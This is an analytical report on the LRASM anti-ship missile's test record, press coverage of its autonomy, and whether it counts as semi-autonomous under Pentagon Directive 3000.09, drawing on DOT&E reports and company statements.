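LRASM has hit moving ships in tests since 2013, and American aircraft have carried it in service since 2018. But most of those tests took place in easy conditions, and the public results contain little information about how the missile handles jamming, decoys or neutral ships.

### The test of 27 August 2013

A B-1 bomber from Dyess Air Force Base in Texas flew to the Point Mugu Sea Range, off southern California, and released the first LRASM prototype to fly on its own. According to DARPA, the missile followed a pre-planned route and switched to autonomous guidance about halfway to its destination. It then detected a moving, unmanned ship 260 feet (79 metres) long and guided itself to the desired spot on it. A Navy F/A-18 followed the missile, which carried an inert warhead.

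DARPA designed the test mainly to check how the missile flew and how its sensors and other subsystems performed, and said the hit went beyond those objectives. Its announcement doesn't mention any jamming of GPS or the data link. The flight therefore showed that the missile could finish an attack with its own sensors, but not that it could do so despite enemy interference.

DARPA's announcement mentions only one ship, and Lockheed Martin's mentions a single "maritime target". The claim that there were three ships, and that the missile engaged only its assigned target, appears to come from a report by Graham Warwick in Aviation Week on 6 September 2013, the day of DARPA's announcement. Warwick wrote that the aim was to stress the sensors and that they detected all three ships. Only people in the programme could have known what the sensors detected, so the information probably came from DARPA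 or one of its contractors. In October, Defense Media Network also reported three moving ships in the test area.

In StrategyPage's *A True Autonomous Hunter-Killer Missile* (2013), the bomber sends the missile towards three ships, and the missile flies a search pattern, finds one of them and hits it. This reads as if any of the three would have been an acceptable target and the missile chose among them, whereas in Warwick's version a person chose the ship. Whether a person or the missile made the choice became a public dispute after the New York Times wrote about the test in 2014.

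Warwick's version is more credible because it is earlier and more specific, and because it fits Lockheed Martin's statement that the missile "positively identified" its target. That statement would mean little if any ship had been an acceptable target. StrategyPage also calls the ships destroyer-sized, although American destroyers are about twice as long.

If all three ships were 260-foot target vessels of the same type, they would have looked much alike to the infrared seeker, and the missile would have had to tell them apart by their radio signals or positions. DARPA did not explain which the missile used. Telling ships apart by position works only while the cue is recent, so a success that relied on position would be weak evidence that the missile could pick out the right ship with an old cue.

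### From prototype to Navy missile

A B-1 also launched the second prototype, on 12 November 2013, in the test where the crew updated the target over the data link. DARPA's *LRASM Prototype Scores 2nd Successful Flight Test* (2013) reports that the missile again hit a moving 260-foot ship with an inert warhead. Lockheed Martin (2013) adds that it descended for its final approach and verified the target before hitting it.

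In the third test, on 4 February 2015, the missile flew a series of planned waypoints and then detected, tracked and avoided an object the testers had put in its path. DARPA called the prototypes "three-for-three", but its account of this flight mentions no target ship, so only the first two flights are evidence that the missile could find and hit one.

Lockheed Martin also launched test missiles from ship-type launchers between 2013 and 2017. These flights mainly tested the booster and launch equipment. In July 2016, one of these missiles flew from a Navy test ship to an endpoint that planners had set in advance.

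The Navy's own flight tests began on 17 August 2017, when a B-1B fired a missile nearly the same as the production version. Aerospace Testing International described this as the first end-to-end test of the system. The Navy said the test had proved that the missile could identify and attack a moving target at sea.

Al Defaiya's *LM's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile Performs New Flight Test* (2017) reported another flight in December, this time with the B-1B firing against multiple targets. A missile can hit only one ship, so the other targets may have been there for it to reject. If so, this was the closest thing to a public test of target recognition since August 2013.

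In March 2018 a B-1B launched two production-standard missiles and both hit, according to Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *LRASM moves forward with successful test firing* (2018). AIN's *Six of Six for LRASM as Service Entry Nears* (2018) reported that the weapon identified its intended target before guiding itself to impact. The six successes in the title match the three prototype flights plus the three Navy tests, so they seem to include the 2015 flight, which had no reported target. A second successful two-missile test followed in May 2018.

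DOT&E was more reserved about the same period. It counted six free-flight events from the B-1B, involving eight missiles, in fiscal year 2018, which began in October 2017. It concluded that the missile had engaged the moving ship "with limitations" and called the year's results partially successful. It did not publicly say what the limitations were.

Later tests moved to the Navy's F/A-18 and to LRASM 1.1. The table lists those that DOT&E described.

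| Date | Launch aircraft | What the Navy fired | What DOT&E reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2019 | F/A-18F | Two single missiles and one pair | Partial success, with two hardware failures (DOT&E) |
| September 2020 | Not given | A live firing during the exercise Valiant Shield | No result (DOT&E) |
| August and September 2022 | F/A-18E/F | Three inert missiles at unmanned moving ships | Data for checking simulations, but no verdict (DOT&E) |
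| March 2024 | F/A-18F | Four missiles together at one moving target | The missiles engaged the target (DOT&E) |
| July 2024 | F/A-18F | One complete missile, to measure the damage it does | Instrument problems meant the Navy did not get the damage data (DOT&E) |

The Navy did not begin collecting data for the full operational test of LRASM 1.1 until July 2024, although the title of Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Navy Shoots Four LRASMs in 'Graduation Exercise'* suggests that the missile had finished its tests that March.

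### What the Pentagon's testers found

In an operational test, a military service tries out a weapon in conditions as close to combat as possible. The fleet wanted LRASM urgently, so the first version went into service after a shorter check called a quick reaction assessment. DOT&E wrote in 2019 that the flight tests had not taken place in realistic operational environments. A year later it reported "multiple hardware and software failures" that the Navy was still working on, and urged the Navy to test LRASM 1.1 under the full range of expected conditions.

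The Navy planned that test for fiscal year 2023, but delays in producing hardware pushed it back. DOT&E reported that the Navy decided to field LRASM 1.1 without waiting for the test, and the missile reached the fleet in November 2023.

By the end of fiscal year 2024, DOT&E still had too little data to judge whether LRASM 1.1 was effective. It confirmed that the missile could hit its target under the "benign conditions" of the tests so far, in which the surroundings and the enemy threat posed little difficulty. It asked for more realistic threats in future flights and planned to issue a classified report on the complete results the following year.

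Such gaps are common among new American weapons. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) notes that 10 of its 28 evaluations that year lacked the data for a full assessment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has warned that the drive to field weapons faster could outpace DOT&E, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

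DOT&E's public entries on LRASM for fiscal years 2017 to 2024 contain no results on jamming, decoys or neutral ships. The office sent classified reports to officials in 2018, 2020 and 2023, so the Navy may know much more than it has released.

Flight tests alone could hardly fill the gap. Testers try to keep merchant ships away from a live range because even an inert missile can kill, as the Harpoon that hit the *Jagvivek* did in 1988. Simulations can include crowded water and a determined enemy, and the Navy depends on them for the harder cases. But it first has to show that their predictions match real flights, which has been difficult for years.

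According to DOT&E, the main problem in fiscal years 2017 and 2018 was modelling the radio-frequency sensor. In the next two years, the live tests were too limited for the Navy to finish checking the simulation. By 2022 the Navy still had too little flight data, and DOT&E reported that it left the simulation out of its quick assessment of LRASM 1.1. In 2024 DOT&E was still asking the Navy to finish the checks.

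More flights of the same kind would be of limited help. A shot at one ship in benign conditions can confirm that the simulation handles that case, but it gives much less reason to trust the simulation's predictions for a busy strait where an enemy is using decoys.

The Navy has also gathered data by flying the missile's sensors and control unit in a Sabreliner business jet. It had completed 54 of these test runs by the end of fiscal year 2017, and it used a Sabreliner again for LRASM 1.1 in 2021. The jet can point the sensors at real ships without endangering anyone. DOT&E said the 2021 flights provided data for improving the targeting algorithms, which it expected to affect the missile's performance more than anything else. It did not say what ships the sensors observed or how often the software misidentified one.

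### In service

The Navy declared the missile ready for early use on the B-1B in October 2018, according to DOT&E. A later DOT&E report dates its fielding to December, probably because the first missiles arrived then. The Navy's F/A-18E/F Super Hornet followed in November 2019.

The number of aircraft types using LRASM grew quickly in 2026. On 27 June, a B-2 stealth bomber fired one in the Philippine Sea during a sinking exercise, in which forces attack a retired ship. D'Urso (2026), in *B-2 Spirit Stealth Bomber Employs AGM-158C LRASM in SINKEX*, reports that the missile struck a vessel that the Air Force did not identify. It may have been the decommissioned USS *Juneau*, at which a Japanese submarine fired a torpedo the same day.

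The exercise revealed that the B-2 could use LRASM. It is weaker evidence that the missile can recognise targets, because the target was a retired ship with no crew to manoeuvre it, launch decoys or switch off a radar.

Australia declared its first LRASM capability in September 2026, on the Super Hornets of its air force's No. 1 Squadron. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Completes First Phase of LRASM F-35C Flight Science Program* (2026) had shown a missile in flight after release from one of the squadron's aircraft. The US Navy is also preparing the F-35C to carry the missile. News that the B-52 would get it came in October, and Newdick expects the new B-21 bomber to follow.

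The Navy announced delivery of the 500th LRASM on 1 December 2026, according to Dimitratos (2026) on the Greek defence site Onalert. It is unclear whether that number includes missiles for the Air Force. The Air Force bought 27 in fiscal year 2024, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports plans for 549 more over the following five years. Dimitratos describes a later plan for up to 11,200 missiles in five to seven years, counting both LRASM and the land-attack JASSM.

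The missiles in service also change after delivery. In November 2026 Bahtic reported that BAE Systems had upgraded the software of the radio-frequency sensor without changing its hardware. BAE said it had tested the new software extensively. The upgrade may well reduce errors, but results from 2018 or 2022 came from missiles with older software, possibly in the part that identifies ships.

It is unclear whether anyone has fired LRASM in combat. Dimitratos writes that American forces used JASSM extensively in the 2026 campaign against Iran, and gives this as a reason the Air Force is pushing to produce more of both missiles. He does not mention LRASM being used there. JASSM's record against land targets would not show how well LRASM's sensors and software recognise ships.

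### How much the hits can prove

Public tests show that LRASM can find a moving ship with its own sensors and hit it. Published accounts describe a total of about 25 missiles fired at ships from 2013 to the end of fiscal year 2024, which is too few to show how often it would hit the wrong ship.

Even if all 25 missiles hit the right ship, which DOT&E has not said, that would only rule out error rates above about 11% at the usual 95% confidence level. A missile that picked the wrong ship in 11% of its shots would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 25 shots. To rule out error rates above 1%, the Navy would need about 300 shots without a mistake. At the 2024 price of $3.24 million each, the missiles alone would cost nearly a billion dollars.

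That calculation assumes that every shot gave the missile a chance to hit the wrong ship. If the target was the only ship within reach of its sensors, the shot is no evidence of whether the missile can tell ships apart. In public accounts, only the tests of August 2013 and December 2017 clearly had more than one ship in the area. If there were three each time, a missile choosing among them at random would have had a one-in-nine chance of hitting the right ship both times.

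## What did the press say in 2014, and was it right?

In *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill*, Markoff (2014) described LRASM in the New York Times as a weapon that chooses its own targets. He opened with the 2013 test off California. In his account, pilots on the B-1 bomber directed the missile at first, but halfway to its destination it "severed communication with its operators". Then, without human oversight, it "decided which of three ships to attack", dropped to just above the water and struck a 260-foot unmanned freighter.

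Markoff followed this scene with a broader warning that, according to some scientists, arms makers were developing weapons that rely on artificial intelligence to decide "what to target and whom to kill". In the text that India's Deccan Herald reprinted, his other examples included Britain's Brimstone missile, which attacks tanks, and Israel's Harpy, which attacks radars. He listed Norway among the countries already deploying such weapons, but further down he wrote that Norway only planned to buy the weapon in question, the Joint Strike Missile.

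The article is dated Wednesday 12 November 2014, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots lists it as a front-page story. The next day, delegates from dozens of countries met in Geneva to consider whether the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, should also restrict autonomous ones. Most of the weapons that worried campaigners did not exist yet, but LRASM had already hit a ship.

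### The people quoted and the Pentagon's reply

Markoff quoted five people, but only two talked about LRASM itself. One was Gubrud, the physicist who wants such weapons banned. He said the missile would be "operating autonomously when it searches for the enemy fleet" and called it "artificial intelligence outside human control". He was describing the search and did not say the missile had picked one of the three ships in the test.

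The other was Scharre, who had led the working group that wrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. He said, "It's valid to ask if this crosses the line." He answered that question in his 2018 book, *Army of None*, arguing that people choose LRASM's targets and that the technology "hardly warrants these breathless treatments".

The remaining three spoke about autonomous weapons in general. Steve Omohundro, a physicist and artificial intelligence specialist, said that an arms race had already begun. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wanted countries to keep "meaningful" human control over selecting targets, and compared it to a commander's control over troops.

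Peter Asaro co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, to which Gubrud also belongs. He asked whether people designate the targets or the systems decide for themselves what counts as a target. For LRASM, this was the most useful question in the article, and Markoff had already answered it in his opening scene, though he gave no source for that scene.

Markoff also reported the Pentagon's position that the missile is only semi-autonomous and that humans are sufficiently represented in its targeting and killing decisions. He did not name an official or explain what the humans do, but he had just explained that a person chooses the target of a semi-autonomous weapon. So if the Pentagon was right, the missile had not decided which of the three ships to attack. Markoff printed both accounts without pointing out that they conflict.

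### Checking the opening scene

DARPA's announcement of the test and Gresham's article for Defense Media Network, both from 2013, can be used to check the scene. Gresham quotes Artie Mabbett, DARPA's manager for the programme. Both accounts came out about a year before Markoff's article, so neither was a response to it.

| Claim | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots first directed the missile | Contradicted for the August test | DARPA described a pre-planned route |
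| The missile severed communication | Undecidable | DARPA reported a change of guidance halfway, but nothing about a radio link |
| It acted without human oversight | Undecidable | A fighter followed it, but it is not public whether anyone could have stopped it |
| There were three ships | Supported | Gresham described all three |
| The missile decided which ship to attack | Contradicted | Mabbett said the testers had told it which one |
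| It flew low and hit a 260-foot unmanned ship | Supported | DARPA gave the length, and Lockheed Martin reported the descent |
| The ship was a freighter | Contradicted | Gresham described a target vessel made to look like a warship |
| Such weapons pick whom to kill | Contradicted for LRASM | Its sensors and software recognise ships, not people |

Markoff wrote that the test took place on "a bright fall day", but the test with three ships was on 27 August. Markoff may have combined it with the second test, on 12 November, which would explain the season and the mention of pilots. But even in that test, the crew only updated the target and did not steer the missile.

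According to the 2013 accounts, the missile flew itself from the moment of its release in August, so nobody was steering it even before the halfway switch to autonomous guidance, which Markoff described as the moment when people lost control of it.

DARPA's announcement contains nothing about the missile cutting a link. A missile can guide itself while its data link stays open, so a switch to autonomous guidance doesn't mean that communication ended. If the link was unused or turned off, the testers would have planned that. The word "severed" suggests that the missile shut its operators out.

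Whether the missile had human oversight depends on the definition. A Navy F/A-18 followed the missile, so someone was watching, but apparently no one approved the target after the sensors found it. Oversight usually means something between the two and includes the power to intervene. Missile ranges normally require a radio system that lets safety officers destroy a missile that strays. If this missile had one, people could have stopped the attack, but neither DARPA nor Lockheed Martin mentioned one.

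The most important claim is that the missile decided which ship to attack, and Mabbett contradicted it. He told Defense Media Network in 2013 that the missile had detected all the targets and engaged only the one "we had told it to". Mabbett ran the programme and had an interest in making it look good. But he was praising the sensors, and there was not yet a public dispute about who had chosen the ship. His statement also fits Lockheed Martin's press release from September 2013, which described the missile as built to destroy "specific targets within a group of ships".

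In September 2013, StrategyPage had already given much the same account as Markoff. That month BAE Systems announced a "first-of-its-kind autonomous missile test" in which its sensor had "autonomously located and targeted" a moving ship. A reporter who relied on that release could reasonably conclude that the missile had chosen its own target.

There is also some truth in Markoff's version, because the public record shows that the missile had to work out which of the three ships was its assigned target. Gresham wrote that the testers stacked cargo containers on the ships to make them look like naval escorts and fitted them with transmitters that imitated enemy radars. The missile detected all three ships by these signals and then identified the right one. This suggests that it told them apart at least partly by their radio emissions, although Gresham doesn't mention whether each ship had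 a different transmitter.

The containers may also explain why he called the ship a freighter. The mistake is small, but it wrongly suggests that the missile picked out a merchant ship, when the testers had tried to make the target look like a warship.

The claim about "whom to kill" fits LRASM least. None of the weapons Markoff named identifies individual people. A hit in combat would probably kill sailors, so choosing a ship does in effect mean choosing its crew, but in that sense the Exocet that locked on to the *Atlantic Conveyor* in 1982 also picked whom to kill, with a far simpler seeker. Reporters often don't write their own headlines, but this phrase is also in the article's text.

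Markoff was more accurate about the missile's design. He wrote that it was intended to fly hundreds of miles out of radio contact and to manoeuvre around radars by itself, which DARPA's stated goals and Lockheed Martin's video support. The photo caption, preserved in War News Updates' *The Day Is Fast Approaching When Robots And Software Decides Who Gets Killed* (2014), was also more careful than the article's opening. It correctly described the prototype as "designed to maneuver without human control" and left open who chooses the target.

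### From "autonomous" to "semi-autonomous"

Around the time of the article, Lockheed Martin changed how it described the missile. In *Army of None*, Scharre traced the change by comparing versions of the company's web page. In October 2014 the page had some form of the word "autonomous" in three places. By mid-December, the company had replaced it with "semiautonomous" in several of them and added that this kind of guidance "gets LRASM safely to the enemy area". By May 2017 both words were gone, and the company referred only to "precision routing and guidance" and "advanced guidance".

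Dated press releases and later versions of the page confirm most of this and extend it.

| Date | Where | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2013 | Lockheed Martin press release | "autonomous, precision-guided anti-ship standoff missile" |
| 17 September 2013 | Lockheed Martin press release | "cruises autonomously, day or night" |
| October 2014 | Company web page, as Scharre reports it | "autonomous capability" |
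| December 2014 | The same page, as Scharre reports it | "semiautonomous guidance capability" |
| February 2015 | Company statement, reprinted by Army Recognition | "precision-guided anti-ship standoff missile" |
| August 2017 | Lockheed Martin's *LRASM Tactical Configuration Takes First Flight from USAF B-1B* (2017) | "precision-guided, anti-ship standoff missile" |
| April 2026 | Lockheed Martin web page | "navigating semi-autonomously to the target" |

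The 2015 and 2017 releases use nearly the same standard sentence as the 2013 release, without the word "autonomous". Scharre's account ends in 2017 and needs an update, because "semi-autonomously" later returned, as the last row shows. That word now describes how the missile navigates, while the dispute is about how it selects a target.

The Navy and BAE Systems changed their wording in the same way. In an older text on the programme, reprinted by Army Recognition, "autonomous guidance algorithms" let the missile work from less precise cues. NAVAIR now uses almost the same sentence, but with "semi-autonomous". BAE emphasised autonomy in 2013, but its *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) RF Sensor* refers to "semi-autonomous guidance". DARPA's 2013 announcement is still online with the word "autonomous".

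The article, or the Geneva debate around it, probably prompted Lockheed Martin's first change. Scharre's two copies of the page from 2014 date from 20 October and 16 December, so the company rewrote it within an eight-week period that included both events. The company had another reason to prefer "semiautonomous", since the directive requires a senior review for some autonomous weapons but not for semi-autonomous ones. But that reason had existed since 2012, before both of the company's 2013 releases, so it doesn't explain the timing.

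The new wording doesn't mean that the missile itself changed. Engineers could hardly have redesigned its targeting in eight weeks, and Scharre also presumes that only the language was different. Lockheed Martin's press releases support him. They describe the tests of August 2013 and August 2017 in almost identical words, except that "autonomous guidance" in the 2013 release became "mid-course guidance" in the 2017 release.

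Engineers often call a missile's guidance autonomous when it steers without outside commands, whereas the directive reserves "autonomous weapon system" for weapons that can select their own targets. The company's older description of LRASM as autonomous could have been correct in the engineering sense even if the missile never met the directive's definition, so it should not be treated as an admission that LRASM was an autonomous weapon.

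The company's vocabulary was inconsistent even before the article. In 2014, while the company was still hoping for a Navy contract, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the company's programme manager, Dick Tate, had described electronics that permit "man-in-the-loop" guidance, in which a person can take part, during the final phase. That would require a working data link in the phase when the missile is supposed to work without one. Tate may have meant an option for attacks where the link survives.

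Another edit is more informative. In the older description, as Army Recognition copied it, "autonomous capability" lets the weapon use rough cues "to locate, track and attack its target". In the current one, "advanced guidance operation" lets it find and destroy its "pre-defined target". "Pre-defined" implies that people decided something about the target before launch, but as Scharre points out, they could have chosen one particular ship or only a type of target, such as enemy ships.

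### How the story changed

Other outlets quickly repeated the boldest part of the article. Spaeth wrote in The Week that the missiles could "choose their own targets" (*The U.S. military is testing missiles that can steer themselves*). He included the official denial but added that experts disagreed, and ended with a reference to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

On 19 November, a week after the Geneva meeting, Scharre and Horowitz (2014) responded in Politico to the wider debate, arguing that some activists were blurring the line between killer robots and smart weapons. They pointed out that homing torpedoes have had some autonomy since the Second World War. In a note about the piece, *Are "precision-guided munitions" really "killer robots"?*, Horowitz and Scharre (2014) stressed the role of guided weapons in reducing civilian suffering.

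Their comparison is a fair argument against calling every homing missile a killer robot. But it doesn't settle whether LRASM is one, because LRASM has to tell its target apart from other ships as well as home in on it.

The Times gave a different account of LRASM in 2016. Markoff (2016), in *Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons*, covered a study by Scharre on how autonomous weapons could fail. Markoff wrote that "a human operator will initially select a target" and that the American military had no advanced autonomous weapons in its arsenal. He explained that LRASM was controversial because it would fly several hundred miles out of contact and then automatically identify and attack an enemy ship. This account is much closer to the public record than his opening scene from 2014, although he did not mention that he had described the missile differently before.

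In April 2016 Markoff covered the missile again, and *Should Humans Have Final Say on Firing Robot Weapons?* (Low, 2016) reprinted his article. This time he wrote that a person launched the missile at a "targeted ship" and that it would "make final targeting decisions autonomously". That could mean the missile chooses which ship to attack, or only that it checks whether a detected ship is the assigned one. Supporters and critics of the missile could both accept this description because they would read it differently.

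Gubrud made a different objection in that article, saying that LRASM was mainly meant to threaten China and Russia and would probably be used only in the opening shots of a nuclear war. This criticizes the missile's purpose, and it would apply equally if a pilot steered the missile all the way to the ship. Bonnie Docherty, a Harvard law lecturer who had written a report calling for human control over weapons, raised two points about autonomy. She said that the ability to recall a weapon might be crucial in any ban, and she urged governments to publish more about specific technologies so that others could judge how much control those technologies need.

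That October, Rosenberg and Markoff (2016) repeated the original claim on the front page of the Times, writing in *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'* that the Pentagon "has tested missiles that can decide what to attack". They did not name LRASM, but in a copy of the article on the website Transcend, the words "decide what to attack" link to the 2014 story. Eight months before their article, the Times had reported that a person selects the missile's target.

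The trade press now uses the language that Lockheed Martin dropped, though as a selling point. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force orders artificial intelligence (AI)-enabled anti-ship missiles with imaging infrared sensors* (2025) lists "autonomous targeting" among LRASM's abilities. That phrase alone is no better evidence of how the missile works than the company's "semi-autonomous". The same magazine's *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range* is more specific, reporting that the C-3 version adds machine learning to help tell targets apart. If so, "artificial intelligence" may describe C-3 better than it described the prototype Markoff wrote about.

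## Is it semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's rules?

In 2014 the New York Times reported that the Pentagon considered LRASM only semi-autonomous, and the Navy's web page now calls the missile's guidance semi-autonomous. Neither explained why. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on how it reviews any particular weapon under its autonomy rules. But the rules are public, and enough is known about LRASM to check how well the label fits.

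The Pentagon issued its rules, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and replaced them with a new version in January 2023. The 2012 version applied when LRASM became a formal Navy programme in 2014 and when it first entered service in 2018. The 2023 version was in force by the time LRASM 1.1 reached the fleet in November 2023.

### The definitions

The current version of the rules, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone activates it, it "can select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous one is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. To engage a target means to use force against it, so both kinds of weapon may carry out the attack alone, but only an autonomous weapon may also select the target.

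The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), drew the same line in slightly different words.

| Term | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Person who selects the target | "Human operator" | "Operator", which the glossary defines as a person |
| Target selection | The "determination" that a weapon is to engage a target or a specific group of targets | The "identification" of a target or group "for engagement" |
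| Specific target group | No definition | "A discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular flotilla, but not a class or type of target |

The missing word "human" matters little because, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, the new text still defines an operator as a person, so software can't take that role. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2014 Politico article about killer robots and smart weapons, was by then running the Pentagon office responsible for the policy. Breaking Defense quoted him as calling the revision "not a major policy change".

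The definition of a specific target group matters more. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, called it the most significant clarification in the 2023 text, because people had been unsure how much autonomy a semi-autonomous weapon could have. Under the 2012 text, someone could have argued that "all enemy destroyers" was a specific target group, but the 2023 text rules that out.

The new wording of "target selection" makes LRASM hard to classify. In Lockheed Martin's video, the missile's software identifies object ID:24 as the cruiser and then attacks it. Under a literal reading, this could be the "identification" of a target "for engagement", which would mean that the software selects the target. But the same glossary lists "identifying potential targets" among the jobs that a semi-autonomous weapon may do by itself. The two passages are consistent only if selecting a target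 means designating it for attack, and recognising it later is a separate step. That is close to the 2012 meaning, and since Horowitz described the revision as minor, it is probably what the drafters intended. The directive doesn't settle the philosophical dispute over whether recognising a ship can be separated from deciding to attack it.

Neither definition mentions artificial intelligence, so the machine learning reported for the C-3 version would not by itself change the label, as long as people still selected the targets.

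### What depends on the label

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must give both approvals. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

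Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon does not need this senior review unless it has a mode in which the Pentagon intends it to work autonomously. The directive also exempts some autonomous weapons, mainly those that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks while an operator supervises and can intervene. LRASM would not qualify for that exemption, because it is built to attack ships even when nobody can communicate with it, so it would need the full review if the Pentagon classed it as autonomous.

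For LRASM 1.1, such a review might have made a difference. Before a weapon is fielded, the three officials must verify that it has been tested under realistic conditions, including what an adversary might do. The Navy fielded LRASM 1.1 before its full operational test, and a year later DOT&E still lacked the data to judge whether the missile was effective. Given that, it is hard to see how the officials could have confirmed realistic testing. However, they could have asked the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review, which the directive allows in cases of urgent military need.

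Semi-autonomous weapons still have to meet many of the same standards as autonomous ones. The directive requires realistic testing and a legal review for both, and both must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But if a weapon is classed as semi-autonomous, senior officials don't have to check that it meets these standards before it is fielded.

Since 2023, the directive has also called for a written record of why a weapon doesn't need senior review, made before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to adding a checkbox to the acquisition process so that nobody overlooks the question. The Navy planned to have the C-3 version ready in the summer of 2026, so such a record should exist for it. If it does, it would probably explain the Pentagon's reasoning better than anything now public.

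Another rule applies to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. They should complete their attacks within the time and area that the commander intends. If they can't, they should end the attack or get further instructions from an operator. Scharre points out that the limit on area was new in 2023. An LRASM with no data link can't get instructions, so it would have to end the attack. This rule is the closest thing in public documents to an instruction for what the missile should do if it can't find its ship. But the rule names only time and area, along with unspecified "other" constraints, so a missile that attacked the best match inside the right area, in time, might satisfy it even if the match was poor.

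The 2012 text addressed lost communications more directly. It barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from attacking targets that no authorised person had selected, even if the weapon lost contact. The rule probably never covered LRASM, because the aircraft that launched it had crews and the directive listed munitions separately from platforms. A semi-autonomous weapon that failed this rule would have needed senior review, so semi-autonomous weapons have been completely exempt from that review only since 2023, when the Pentagon left the rule out of the new text. The basic requirement is the same, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon makes no exception for lost contact.

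### Missiles that lock on after launch

Some homing missiles lock on to a target before launch, while the crew can still check it. LRASM has to lock on after launch, because its target is beyond the horizon. The directive has a clause on missiles like this, and its wording barely changed between 2012 and 2023.

The clause counts such a missile as semi-autonomous if its users rely on tactics, techniques and procedures to maximise the chance that the only targets in the seeker's "acquisition basket" are ones an operator has selected. This is the area in which the seeker can find and lock on to a target once it is switched on. The clause therefore depends on people aiming and timing the shot so that the seeker has nothing else to find, and doesn't require the missile to recognise anything.

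This suits the Harpoon, whose seeker is fairly crude and whose area of uncertainty is small, but it suits LRASM much less well. At the shipping density in the earlier examples, one other ship per 280 square nautical miles, the chance that an area of *A* square nautical miles contains no other ship is e^(−*A*/280) if ships are scattered at random.

| Shot | Area to search | Chance that no other ship is in it |
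|---|---|---|
| Harpoon at its full published range, fresh cue | 52 square nautical miles | 83% |
| LRASM at 200 nautical miles, fresh cue | 400 | 24% |
| LRASM at 200 nautical miles, cue 30 minutes old | 2,200 | 0.04% |

The figures are for a seeker that searches the whole area of uncertainty. Crews can make it more likely that the chosen ship is the only one in the basket by waiting until it is away from other ships, or by sending an update late in the flight. But with an old cue and no data link, no procedure will reliably ensure this. LRASM therefore needs software to single out the chosen ship, while the Harpoon relies on the crew's aim and timing.

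That doesn't disqualify LRASM. The clause requires users to "maximize" the probability but sets no minimum, so a crew that did its best in a crowded strait could still comply. The clause is also just one example of what counts as semi-autonomous, and another example in the definition fits LRASM better. It allows a weapon to find, track and identify potential targets by itself and to home in on selected ones, as long as an operator keeps control over the decision to select them.

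In the August 2013 test, three ships were within range of the missile's sensors, so the acquisition basket held more than the assigned target. The shot was semi-autonomous because, according to DARPA's programme manager, the testers had specified which ship the missile should hit.

### One tracked ship

The attack in Lockheed Martin's video easily meets the definition of semi-autonomous. The sailor at the console is an operator, the cruiser is an individual target, and the sailor selects it before launch. A satellite finds the enemy group first, which is allowed because even a semi-autonomous weapon itself may bring potential targets to an operator's attention. The missile then plans a detour, searches, recognises the cruiser and homes in on it. Avoiding air defences doesn't involve selecting a target, and the directive lists the other functions among those a semi-autonomous weapon may automate.

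If the crew uses the data link to assign a different ship in flight, the missile is still semi-autonomous. The definition requires an operator to select the target, but not to do so before launch.

Hitting the wrong ship would not make the missile autonomous either. The directive calls this an "unintended engagement", which it defines as using force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Weapons have to keep such errors to "acceptable levels", but the directive gives no figure and says this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. Even a success rate of about one in eight, as in the 1980s simulation of Tomahawk anti-ship missiles, would not by itself have moved that missile out of the semi-autonomous category, though it would have been a reason to call it unreliable.

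The case gets harder as the cue ages. At first, the reported position largely singles out the cruiser, because no similar ship could have reached that spot. Half an hour later, another cruiser of the same class might be there. The target is still nominally the one ship the operator has in mind, but unless the missile's sensors can tell sister ships apart, the description it is using may be no narrower than a type of ship.

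### A particular flotilla

An operator can also select a group. The directive gives "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels" as an example of a specific target group, and it lets a semi-autonomous weapon prioritise targets that an operator has selected. Together, these passages seem to allow a missile to choose which ship in the flotilla to hit.

Under the Pentagon's directive, LRASM could still be labeled semi-autonomous if the Navy fired it at a flotilla and let the software choose among the ships. Lockheed Martin doesn't describe the missile as working this way, and in the company's video each missile has its own assigned ship.

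Markoff wrote in the New York Times that the missile had decided which of three ships to attack. The public evidence contradicts him, but even if he had been right, LRASM could still have counted as semi-autonomous, provided the testers had selected the three ships as a group. The 2012 text of the Pentagon's rules, which was then in force, already allowed specific target groups without defining the term.

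Selecting a group also changes what counts as a mistake. In the Tomahawk simulation, only 22% of the missiles that hit a ship hit their assigned target. If the operator had selected a flotilla that included all the enemy ships, 90% of those same hits would have counted as correct, and only the hits on neutral ships would have been errors.

The directive doesn't limit how many ships a flotilla may have or how far apart they may be. In Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), Noah Tan infers from the repeated word "particular" that a category as broad as armoured vehicles would be too general a target for a semi-autonomous weapon. But he finds that the Pentagon doesn't make clear how tightly bounded a group must be.

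### A flotilla that has scattered

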